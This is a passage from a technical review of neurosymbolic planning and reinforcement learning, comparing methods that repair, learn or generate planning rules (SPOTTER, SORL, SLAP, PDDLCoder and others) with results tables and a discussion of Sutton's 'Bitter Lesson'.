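*SPOTTER* (2020) adds rules for missing steps. In its tests, the agent can solve the first level of a small world by planning with the rules it was given. Those rules aren't enough for the second level, so the agent explores by reinforcement learning until it reaches a state from which the planner can finish the task. It turns what it learned into a new *operator*, a rule for a step with its own preconditions and effects, and can then complete the level by planning. The third level has a quite different goal, but the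 planner can use the new operator without further learning. Learners without this ability eventually earned more reward, but took much longer to do so, over up to two million episodes.

*SPOTTER* starts learning when there is a gap in the rules. SDRL has no comparable mechanism and keeps its last plan when the solver finds no better one.

Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Recover, Discover, Plan*, also reward a robot for getting back to a state from which planning works, but they then extend the vocabulary. Their robot starts with rules that work for simple tasks, such as moving an unobstructed hammer, but it fails when it tries to pick up a hammer in a closed drawer. It first learns a recovery skill, pulling the drawer open. It then looks for a new predicate to explain when the skill is needed, and finds one that amounts to "the drawer is open". This becomes a precondition of picking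 things up.

The first few recoveries fit several explanations. The drawer may have to be open, or the hammer may have to be in an open drawer. To tell which is right, the system creates new practice situations in simulation, such as an open drawer near a different object. Without this extra practice, the success rate in the first stage of training was 10 to 36 percentage points lower.

A robot that only has the recovery skill must fail before it uses it. With the new precondition, the planner can open the drawer in advance. Li and colleagues compared the two directly by giving both robots the same starting knowledge and the same recovery skills. These are the results after the first stage of training in two of their four simulated worlds:

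| World | Tasks | Recovery after failure | Repaired rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered drawer | Like those in training | 68% | 95% |
| Cluttered drawer | New arrangements | 1% | 96% |
| Icy transport | Like those in training | 71% | 92% |
| Icy transport | New arrangements | 0% | 76% |

The rules matter when the arrangement is new. A robot holding an object may need to put it down before it can open the drawer, and it can work this out only if opening the drawer is one of the steps available to the planner. In a test with a real arm, one block started in the corner of a box, and the robot had to move it out before inserting it into a tower. A robot could not recover after a failed insertion, so only the one that planned ahead could apply the skill to this new task.

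A new repair can damage an earlier one. When the robot later learns to push a block away from the hammer, it may nudge the drawer, and the classifier that detects an open drawer may start to make mistakes. Li and colleagues therefore retrain the old classifiers at every stage. In a block-stacking world, skipping this step cut success on new arrangements from 84 to 47 per cent.

The method is hard to set up, because a person has to design a series of tasks that causes the right failures one after another, and the robot has to be able to detect a failure and identify the object responsible. The repaired rule is also harder to read than a human-written one, because its new precondition is a neural classifier, and a person has to test it to find out what it detects.

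The simplest kind of repair deletes a link from the planner's map. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) trained a network to reach nearby points in a maze without walls and then put the agent in mazes with walls. The planner starts by assuming that every move between neighbouring places is possible. When the network fails to get from one place to the next, the planner removes that link and finds another route.

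They compared this with a method that explores the whole maze before planning. To reach a first goal from scratch, the agent that repaired its map needed on average 65, 148 and 209 samples in three mazes. The other method needed 2,080, 10,412 and 17,456, or 32 to 84 times as many. Testing only a first goal favours an agent that doesn't map the whole maze, but this agent also needed fewer samples over a series of goals. It reached 75 goals in about 2,900 to 4,700 samples, while the other method used 100,000 to 300,000 on exploration.

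Knowledge of how the world is structured lets a planner correct several rules after one failure. If the planner has only three possible mazes to consider, hitting a single wall may be enough to identify the right one. With this knowledge, Panda and colleagues roughly halved the number of samples, from 88 to 46.

The first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* has 30 possible one-way links between its six places. Instead of writing a list of 12, an author could start with all 30 and remove the ones that fail. Failures are harder to interpret in SDRL, though, than in Panda and colleagues' method. Their network was fully trained before it was used in a maze with walls, so a failure was evidence about the maze. SDRL's networks are still learning while the planner evaluates them, so an early failure may only mean that a network needs more training. Even a trained network with a success rate of 90 per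 cent fails one attempt in ten. If failures are independent, removing a link only after three in a row would reduce the chance of losing a good one to 1 in 1,000 for any three attempts. Panda and colleagues have so far tested their method only on navigation, and they leave richer rules, such as those written in PDDL, to future work.

| System | What triggers a repair | What changes |
|---|---|---|
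| Zabounidis and colleagues | The first successes, or almost no success | Preconditions, effects and quantities |
| *SPOTTER* | The rules are not enough to reach the goal | A new operator |
| Li and colleagues | A skill fails during a plan | A new skill, new predicates and revised preconditions |
| Panda and colleagues | The network misses a subgoal | Links in the planner's map |

### Tracing a symptom to a rule

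Someone maintaining an SDRL-like system can do much of this by hand. The table starts from what they would notice first.

| Symptom | Likely fault in the rules | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver finds no plan, or never tries an obvious route | A missing step, or a precondition that is too strict | Run the obvious route through the rules and see which one blocks it | Add the step or loosen the precondition, or let the agent explore from where it is stuck |
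| A step never succeeds, although the agent appears to do it | An effect that doesn't happen or doesn't last | Compare the fluents at the end of an attempt with the predicted end state | Delete the effect, or correct the detector if that is at fault |
| A step works from some starting points and not from others | A missing precondition | Look for a fluent that differs between successes and failures | Add it as a precondition, or add a new fluent if none differs |
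| Every step works alone, but one fails after another | A missing side effect or fluent, such as battery charge | Start the second step from where the first one really ends | Add the fluent, or train several ways of finishing the first step |
| Rare successes include extra work that is not in the plan | A quantity that is too low | Read the whole run | Raise the quantity |
| The agent has materials left over and little time for the main task | A quantity that is too high | Count what remains at the end | Lower the quantity |
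| A reliable plan suddenly stops working | A rule that was true and no longer is | Test the steps in order and find the first that fails | Correct that rule before retraining any later step |
| An agent without rules does better | A useful skill that is not strictly necessary | Compare what the two agents practised | Add the skill as an extra training task |

If a step never succeeds, the maintainer should check that the detector works and that the task is not too hard for the network before changing the rule.

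### Where repair runs out

SCALAR can revise its rules only by using a predefined vocabulary, such as the contents of the agent's inventory. It could learn that a table takes three pieces of wood because the vocabulary already included pieces of wood. If the wood also had to be dry, SCALAR could not add that condition to the rule, because the vocabulary has no term for dryness.

Some requirements can't be expressed as preconditions, even when the vocabulary is adequate. A precondition describes a single moment, but an agent waiting for a plant to ripen has to keep eating and drinking. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore tell the language model not to add "has drunk water" as a precondition, since the agent would drink once and later die of thirst. The model is allowed to add an object that helps the agent stay alive, such as a sword, and the network has to learn the rest.

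Errors in the goal or the reward also go undetected, because no step fails. For example, the taxi that stopped delivering passengers carried out every step of its plan correctly.

Li and colleagues' robot can invent predicates only from features the system already records, such as the positions of objects. The same limit applies to Guan and colleagues' policies, which can learn to arrive with a charged battery because the charge is part of the state the learner receives. If nothing measured the charge, arriving charged and arriving flat would count as the same situation, and the reward for variety would not train either policy to visit the dock.

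## Letting data or a language model write the rules

Before rules can be repaired, someone or something must write a first version. Lyu and colleagues supplied SDRL's vocabulary of fluents, detector, causal laws and list of steps by hand. Other systems learn one or more of these parts from data or generate them with a language model.

### Rules learned from play

Jin, Ma and colleagues, in *Creativity of AI* (2022), keep a human-written vocabulary and let the agent learn the rules. For the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, their system, SORL, gets five true-or-false facts: whether the avatar is at the middle ladder, the right ladder, the left ladder or the right door, and whether the key is still in its place. It also gets a function that reads these facts off the screen. It starts with no causal laws and no list of subtasks, and builds both like this:

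1. The agent makes random joystick moves until one of the five facts changes.
2. It records the facts before and after the change, and any points it earned.
3. It turns the record into a rule. Everything that was true or false before becomes a precondition, and everything that changed becomes an effect.
4. Rules with the same effects share one sub-policy, which a deep Q-network learns.
5. A planner looks for a plan worth more than the last one. When the agent has carried out the plan, it goes back to random moves and may find new rules.

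In SORL, a rule's value is the average reward it has earned, plus a bonus that shrinks as its sub-policy becomes reliable. SORL therefore doesn't need R-learning and avoids its convergence problems. But only successful attempts count towards the average, so a rule would apparently keep its value even if its sub-policy collapsed after training, as SDRL's did on the route past the skull.

A longer version of the paper, by Zhuo, Deng and colleagues (2021), prints some of the learned rules. This one covers the climb down from the middle platform:

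```
act0
before:  atMiddleLadder, keyexist
after:   atRightLadder, not atMiddleLadder
reward:  0
```

SORL reached 400 points after 0.7 million samples, while SDRL and the hierarchical DQN both needed more than 1.5 million. It was slower to fetch the key because it practises steps in the order it finds them, and it finds the nearest ones first.

Jin and colleagues attribute the faster finish to rules sharing sub-policies. SORL learned 11 rules but only seven sub-policies. The avatar practised walking to the door before it had the key, so it needed little extra practice afterwards. In their version of SDRL, each rule had its own sub-policy. The original SDRL already merged some of these pairs, so the gap between it and SORL might have been smaller.

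(The published formula for merging rules can't be the one the program used. It combines all the preconditions, so the walk to the door would require the key to be both in its place and gone.)

Even so, the result weakens the case for writing causal laws by hand. SORL solved the room without a list of links or a law about the door. It learned from the score that reaching the door earns 300 points with the key and none without it.

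SORL's results depended heavily on the vocabulary, though. Random moves have to get the avatar from one named place to the next, so SORL can only discover steps between places that are close together. The reading function may also contain hidden knowledge. In the learned rules, the avatar is never between places, and after taking the key it still counts as being at the left ladder, so the function presumably keeps returning the last named place until the avatar reaches another.

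The learned rules use human words, but they are harder to trust than they look because they can include irrelevant preconditions. For example, `act0` requires the key to be present, although the avatar can climb down whether or not it is. SORL needs another rule for the same climb without the key, and each additional unrelated fact could double the number of rules. If five lamps could each be on or off, one climb could have 32 rules, and an explanation of why the avatar climbed down could mention all five lamps.

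Jin and colleagues also tested SORL in the office world, using tables instead of deep networks. It earned rewards faster than hierarchical learning without a planner on all three tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail and delivering both. Reusing what it had learned from the first two tasks roughly halved the samples it needed for the third.

That task also shows a limit of sharing sub-policies by effect. Arriving at the office with both items changes more facts than arriving with one, so SORL created a new sub-policy for it, even though the walk to the office is the same.

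### Symbols that come from skills

A builder who already has working skills can derive the vocabulary from them. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) start from the fact that planning requires determining whether a sequence of skills will work, which depends on where each skill can start and where it ends. For example, if one skill takes the avatar to the lower left ladder and another fetches the key, the second skill can follow the first if it can start from every position where the first can end.

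A symbol, on this view, is a name for a set of low-level situations. The agent can learn its symbols as follows:

1. It runs each skill from many situations and records where the skill worked and where it ended.
2. It trains a classifier to recognise the situations in which each skill can start, and a model of those in which it ends.
3. It checks which end sets fall inside which start sets.
4. It gives the sets arbitrary names and writes the results as planning rules.

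*Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, showed that symbols for preconditions and effects are necessary and sufficient for this kind of planning, so nobody has to guess which fluents matter.

*Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning* later extended the idea to uncertain outcomes by using symbols that name probability distributions. Suppose a jump ends on the left of a ledge 80 per cent of the time and on the right 20 per cent. If the next skill works 95 per cent of the time from the left and 40 per cent from the right, it will work after the jump 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 84 per cent of the time.

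This approach would also help with the fighter who wins with one point of health left. If the next skill fails from that state, the state is outside the skill's start set, and the planner can account for that. The agent's data must include its health, but nobody has to realise in advance that health matters.

The drawback is that the vocabulary depends on the skills. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, points out that adding new high-level skills requires a new representation. He uses this by having the agent learn skills, derive symbols, and then learn more abstract skills in terms of those symbols. But retraining a skill can also change what a familiar symbol refers to, which is a problem for people who read the plans.

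*Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) starts with known symbols and learns the skills, as SDRL does, but from demonstrations instead of rewards. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns both the symbols and the skills from raw demonstrations, and claims to be the first to do so with symbols for relations between objects.

### Can a reader name a learned symbol?

*Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) gets its symbols from a neural network. A simulated robot arm made 160,000 random pick-and-place moves with blocks, and the network learned from these moves to predict how far each block would move. Part of the network could pass on only zeros and ones, and those bits became the symbols, some for single objects and others for pairs.

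A rule records which bits were present before an action, which bits changed, and how often. An invented example in simplified form might look like this:

```
before:  a = 01, b = 10, r1(a,b) = 0
action:  pick up a and release it at b
after:   r1(a,b) = 1   in 80% of cases
         no change     in 20% of cases
```

The network learned whatever bits helped it predict movement, so `r1(a,b)` could mean "a is on b", as a reader would probably guess, but it could equally mean "a moves when b is lifted". If two blocks are wedged side by side, only the second meaning would apply. To settle which is right, someone would have to look at many scenes where the bit is 1 and many where it is 0. A proposed name is only useful if it lets people predict the bit in scenes they haven't seen, and the paper doesn't test this.

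People also can't easily give instructions with symbols that have no names. In these experiments, the goal was a complete arrangement of blocks, which the network translated into bits.

The bits also lose information. The network's average prediction error was 3.3 centimetres when it was restricted to zeros and ones, and 2.0 centimetres without that restriction. Small errors matter because every block had to end up within 5 centimetres of its target. Using only the learned rules, the planner succeeded 72 per cent of the time when the goal was one random action away from the start, and 29 per cent when it was five away.

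Dogangun and colleagues therefore check each symbolic plan with the more precise network before the robot acts. Plans that passed this check worked 94.2 per cent of the time. If no plan passes, the system ignores the symbols and searches through predicted block positions. With this fallback, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time on the goals five actions away.

About 60 per cent of problems needed only the symbols, and planning for these was roughly 155 times faster than searching through positions. Here symbols mainly save computing time. On the harder problems, which people would most want explained, the final plan often comes from the search, and the symbols don't explain it.

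### Shortcuts through a hand-written plan

Good rules and reliable skills can still produce slow plans. In one example from *SLAP* (Liu, Li and Eysenbach, 2025), a robot arm has to put a block where a tower of other blocks is standing. With hand-programmed skills for picking up and placing, the arm removes the tower one block at a time. With SLAP, it learned to pick up the target block first and use it to knock the tower aside.

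The system keeps the human-written symbolic states and looks for new ways to get between them:

1. The planner works through some training tasks with the existing skills and draws a graph of the symbolic states it passes through.
2. SLAP lists pairs of states that no single existing skill connects.
3. It tries random movements from the first state of each pair. If too few of them reach the second state, it drops the pair.
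4. It trains a separate policy for each remaining pair, with a penalty of 1 for every time step.
5. For a new task, it adds the policies that work to the graph, and the planner picks the quickest route.

A quick test with random movements might have ruled out SDRL's three unlearnable subtasks earlier, but such a test can also rule out learnable shortcuts that are hard to find by chance.

SLAP and the original planner both solved every test task in four simulated environments. Plan length is measured in time steps, not symbolic steps.

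| Task | Original plan | With shortcuts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block past an obstacle in two dimensions | 25.9 | 17.6 | 32% |
| Clear a tower and place a block | 245.8 | 79.2 | 68% |
| Take an object from a cluttered drawer | 352.1 | 165.8 | 53% |
| Put toys and a wiper in a bin | 431.8 | 115.2 | 73% |

Four learners without SLAP's planner failed completely on the last three tasks, even though two of them had the same hand-programmed skills as SLAP. Training the shortcuts took six to nine hours for each of these tasks on one graphics processor. It also required a simulator that predicts the result of every movement.

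A person can still read what a shortcut achieves from its start and end, which might be "holding the target block, tower in the way" and "holding the target block, space clear". They can also learn that the robot used the shortcut because removing the blocks one by one takes about three times as long.

But readers can no longer tell from the symbols how the robot will move. With the original skills, "clear the space" meant that a gripper would lift each block and put it down. If the tower were made of glasses, a policy trained only to save time could satisfy the same symbolic description and break them. The programmed skills were gentle even though no rule required it, but training only for speed does not reward gentleness.

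Liu and colleagues acknowledge that execution can be less predictable and suggest adding safety constraints. A builder could also add fluents for damage, but would then have to write some rules again.

### When a language model writes the file

A language model can draft both the vocabulary and the rules from a description in ordinary English. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, give the model a summary of the domain, the names of the actions, the objects, the starting state and the goal. It has to work out the fluents, preconditions and effects itself. The process resembles a programmer fixing code:

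1. The model writes one PDDL file for the domain and another for the problem.
2. A syntax checker reports errors and rejects any edit that contains them.
3. A standard planner searches for a plan. If none exists, it reports clues such as actions that could never happen.
4. A separate prompt asks the language model to criticise the plan. This critic sees the English description but not the PDDL files, so it can't simply accept their assumptions.
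5. The main model decides what to fix or check next, for up to 50 rounds.

The evaluators then run the plan in a simulator that the model had no access to. A file can have correct syntax and still produce no plan, or produce a plan that fails. These are the results for 106 problems in four domains. Laule and colleagues adapted two earlier methods with more rigid procedures, NL2Plan and VML_PDDL, for the comparison.

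| Method and language model | Files parse | Planner finds a plan | Plan works in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder, DeepSeek v4 Flash | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| PDDLCoder, Gemma 4 31b | 92% | 91% | 61% |
| NL2Plan, DeepSeek v4 Flash | 68% | 63% | 45% |
| VML_PDDL, DeepSeek v4 Flash | 51% | 47% | 35% |

A builder who checks only that the planner returns a plan will miss the plans that fail. The Gemma row shows this most clearly. Almost every file that parsed led to a plan, but about a third of those plans failed.

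Laule and colleagues ran each combination once. They used only open-weight models, so stronger models might do better. The choice of model made a large difference, as the same method solved no problems with Llama 4 Scout.

The critic was also important, as the number of working plans fell from 95 to 73 without it. Most of the loss came from a domain in which a robot sorts coloured rings on pegs. The domain's description doesn't state that a ring can't be moved while another sits on top of it, and the generated rules often left this out.

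Even rules that produce a working plan may be false. Rules that allow the robot to pull out a buried ring will still produce a good plan if the problem has no stacked rings. Laule and colleagues don't claim that their domain files match the true domain, partly because several different files could describe it correctly. They also generate a new file for every problem, so a false rule that does no harm in one problem isn't carried over to the next.

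This gap is serious for SDRL because its planner uses one set of rules to propose many plans, and a false rule could cause no harm until a new plan depended on it. A simple extra test would be to use the domain file written for one ring problem on the other 29.

Some benchmarks do compare meaning. Text2World (2025) compares generated rules, including their preconditions and effects, with a reference file. Planetarium, by Zuo and colleagues, gives the model a correct domain file and tests whether its description of the starting state and goal is equivalent to the reference. They found that about 96 per cent of GPT-4o's problem files parsed and 94 per cent had a solution, but only about 25 per cent had the right meaning. GPT-4o is an old model, and describing a problem is a different task from writing causal laws. Still, the gap shows that the share of files that parse or have a solution is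 a poor guide to the share that are correct.

Even a correct file would cover only part of what SDRL needs. If the language model invents a fluent called `ring-blocked`, someone still has to build a detector for it, and a network has to learn to carry out the steps. SCALAR shows one way to fill this gap by having a language model write code that detects when a skill is complete.

### What each route asks of a person

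The published results measure different things, so they can't rank the routes by accuracy. They do show where the human work moves.

| Route | What a person still supplies | Measured result | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDRL | Vocabulary, detector, rules and list of steps | 400 points after 1.5 million samples | Named rules and steps |
| Jin and colleagues | Vocabulary and detector | 400 points after 0.7 million samples | Named rules with irrelevant conditions |
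| Dogangun and colleagues | Object positions and a pick-and-place skill | 29 to 72% success with rules alone | Bits without names |
| SLAP | Vocabulary, rules, skills and simulator | All tasks solved, in 32 to 73% less time | Named start and end states, unfamiliar movements |
| Laule and colleagues | English description and action names | 90% of plans worked | Named rules that may be false |

None of these papers reports how many hours of human work its method took. Writing an English description is probably the quickest, but anyone who relies on the resulting rules then has to check them. The misplaced push in PEORL's printed laws suggests that checking rules isn't easy. A file written by a language model may also use plausible names throughout, which makes a false rule look familiar.

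For a builder who wants people to question the plan, the vocabulary is the worst part to leave to data or a language model. People can notice and delete an unnecessary precondition if it is written in clear terms, but with `r1(a,b)` they have to work out what it means before they can object to anything. The rules and the steps are easier to hand over because a planner or a simulator can test them.

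### The bitter lesson

The broadest objection to this hand-written structure comes from Richard Sutton, who helped invent options. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argues that AI researchers have repeatedly made the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then stalls, and a more general method overtakes the program by using far more computation.

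Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, while many researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game. He concludes that the world is too complex for people to write down what they know about it, and that they should build only the methods that let a machine discover such things for itself.

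Go-Explore fits his argument well, since it scored far higher in *Montezuma's Revenge* without causal laws. SORL is a smaller example, since it had no hand-written laws and still learned the room faster than SDRL.

Sutton's objection applies to SDRL's six places, the links between them and the nine causal laws, but not to its planner. The planner is a search program, and Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that will keep improving with more computation. A system that learned its own symbols and then planned with them would be close to what he recommends.

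Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days in "A Better Lesson". He argued that the successful systems still contained human ingenuity. For example, image-recognition networks work as well as they do partly because people designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears. Brooks also objected to the amounts of data and electricity that the general methods use. SDRL's designers could similarly argue that their rules are one more design choice. But the comparison is limited, because the same image network can learn thousands of kinds of object, whereas a law about the lower left ladder is useful in one room.

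Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, replied that computation is not enough without data. He expects learning to work better where a simulator or a huge dataset is available, but thinks built-in knowledge still matters where data is scarce or a system has to cope with unfamiliar situations. The case for built-in knowledge is therefore stronger for robots than for Atari games, because a kitchen robot can't repeat a task millions of times overnight as a program can with a game. Chen and colleagues likewise write that scaling alone "currently appears insufficient" for efficient long-horizon planning and acting, though they were introducing a symbolic alternative.

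Another answer is that Sutton's essay is about performance. A larger network might score higher in every room without producing a plan its owner can read. Readable plans are a good reason to keep some symbols, but only if people understand and correct such plans better, which user studies have barely begun to test.

Language models complicate the argument, because they learn human knowledge from text by general methods. A planning file written by PDDLCoder contains facts about rings and pegs that no programmer put there. But the same kind of model can write the plan directly, without the file. When Laule and colleagues asked DeepSeek v4 Flash to reason step by step and give a plan, it succeeded on 75 per cent of problems, well above both older methods that wrote PDDL but 15 percentage points below PDDLCoder.

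The direct approach failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest problem in the test. If stronger models make the direct approach work as well, saving effort on long plans will no longer be a reason to write the rules down. A person checking a plan of several hundred steps would still need a statement of what each step is supposed to do.
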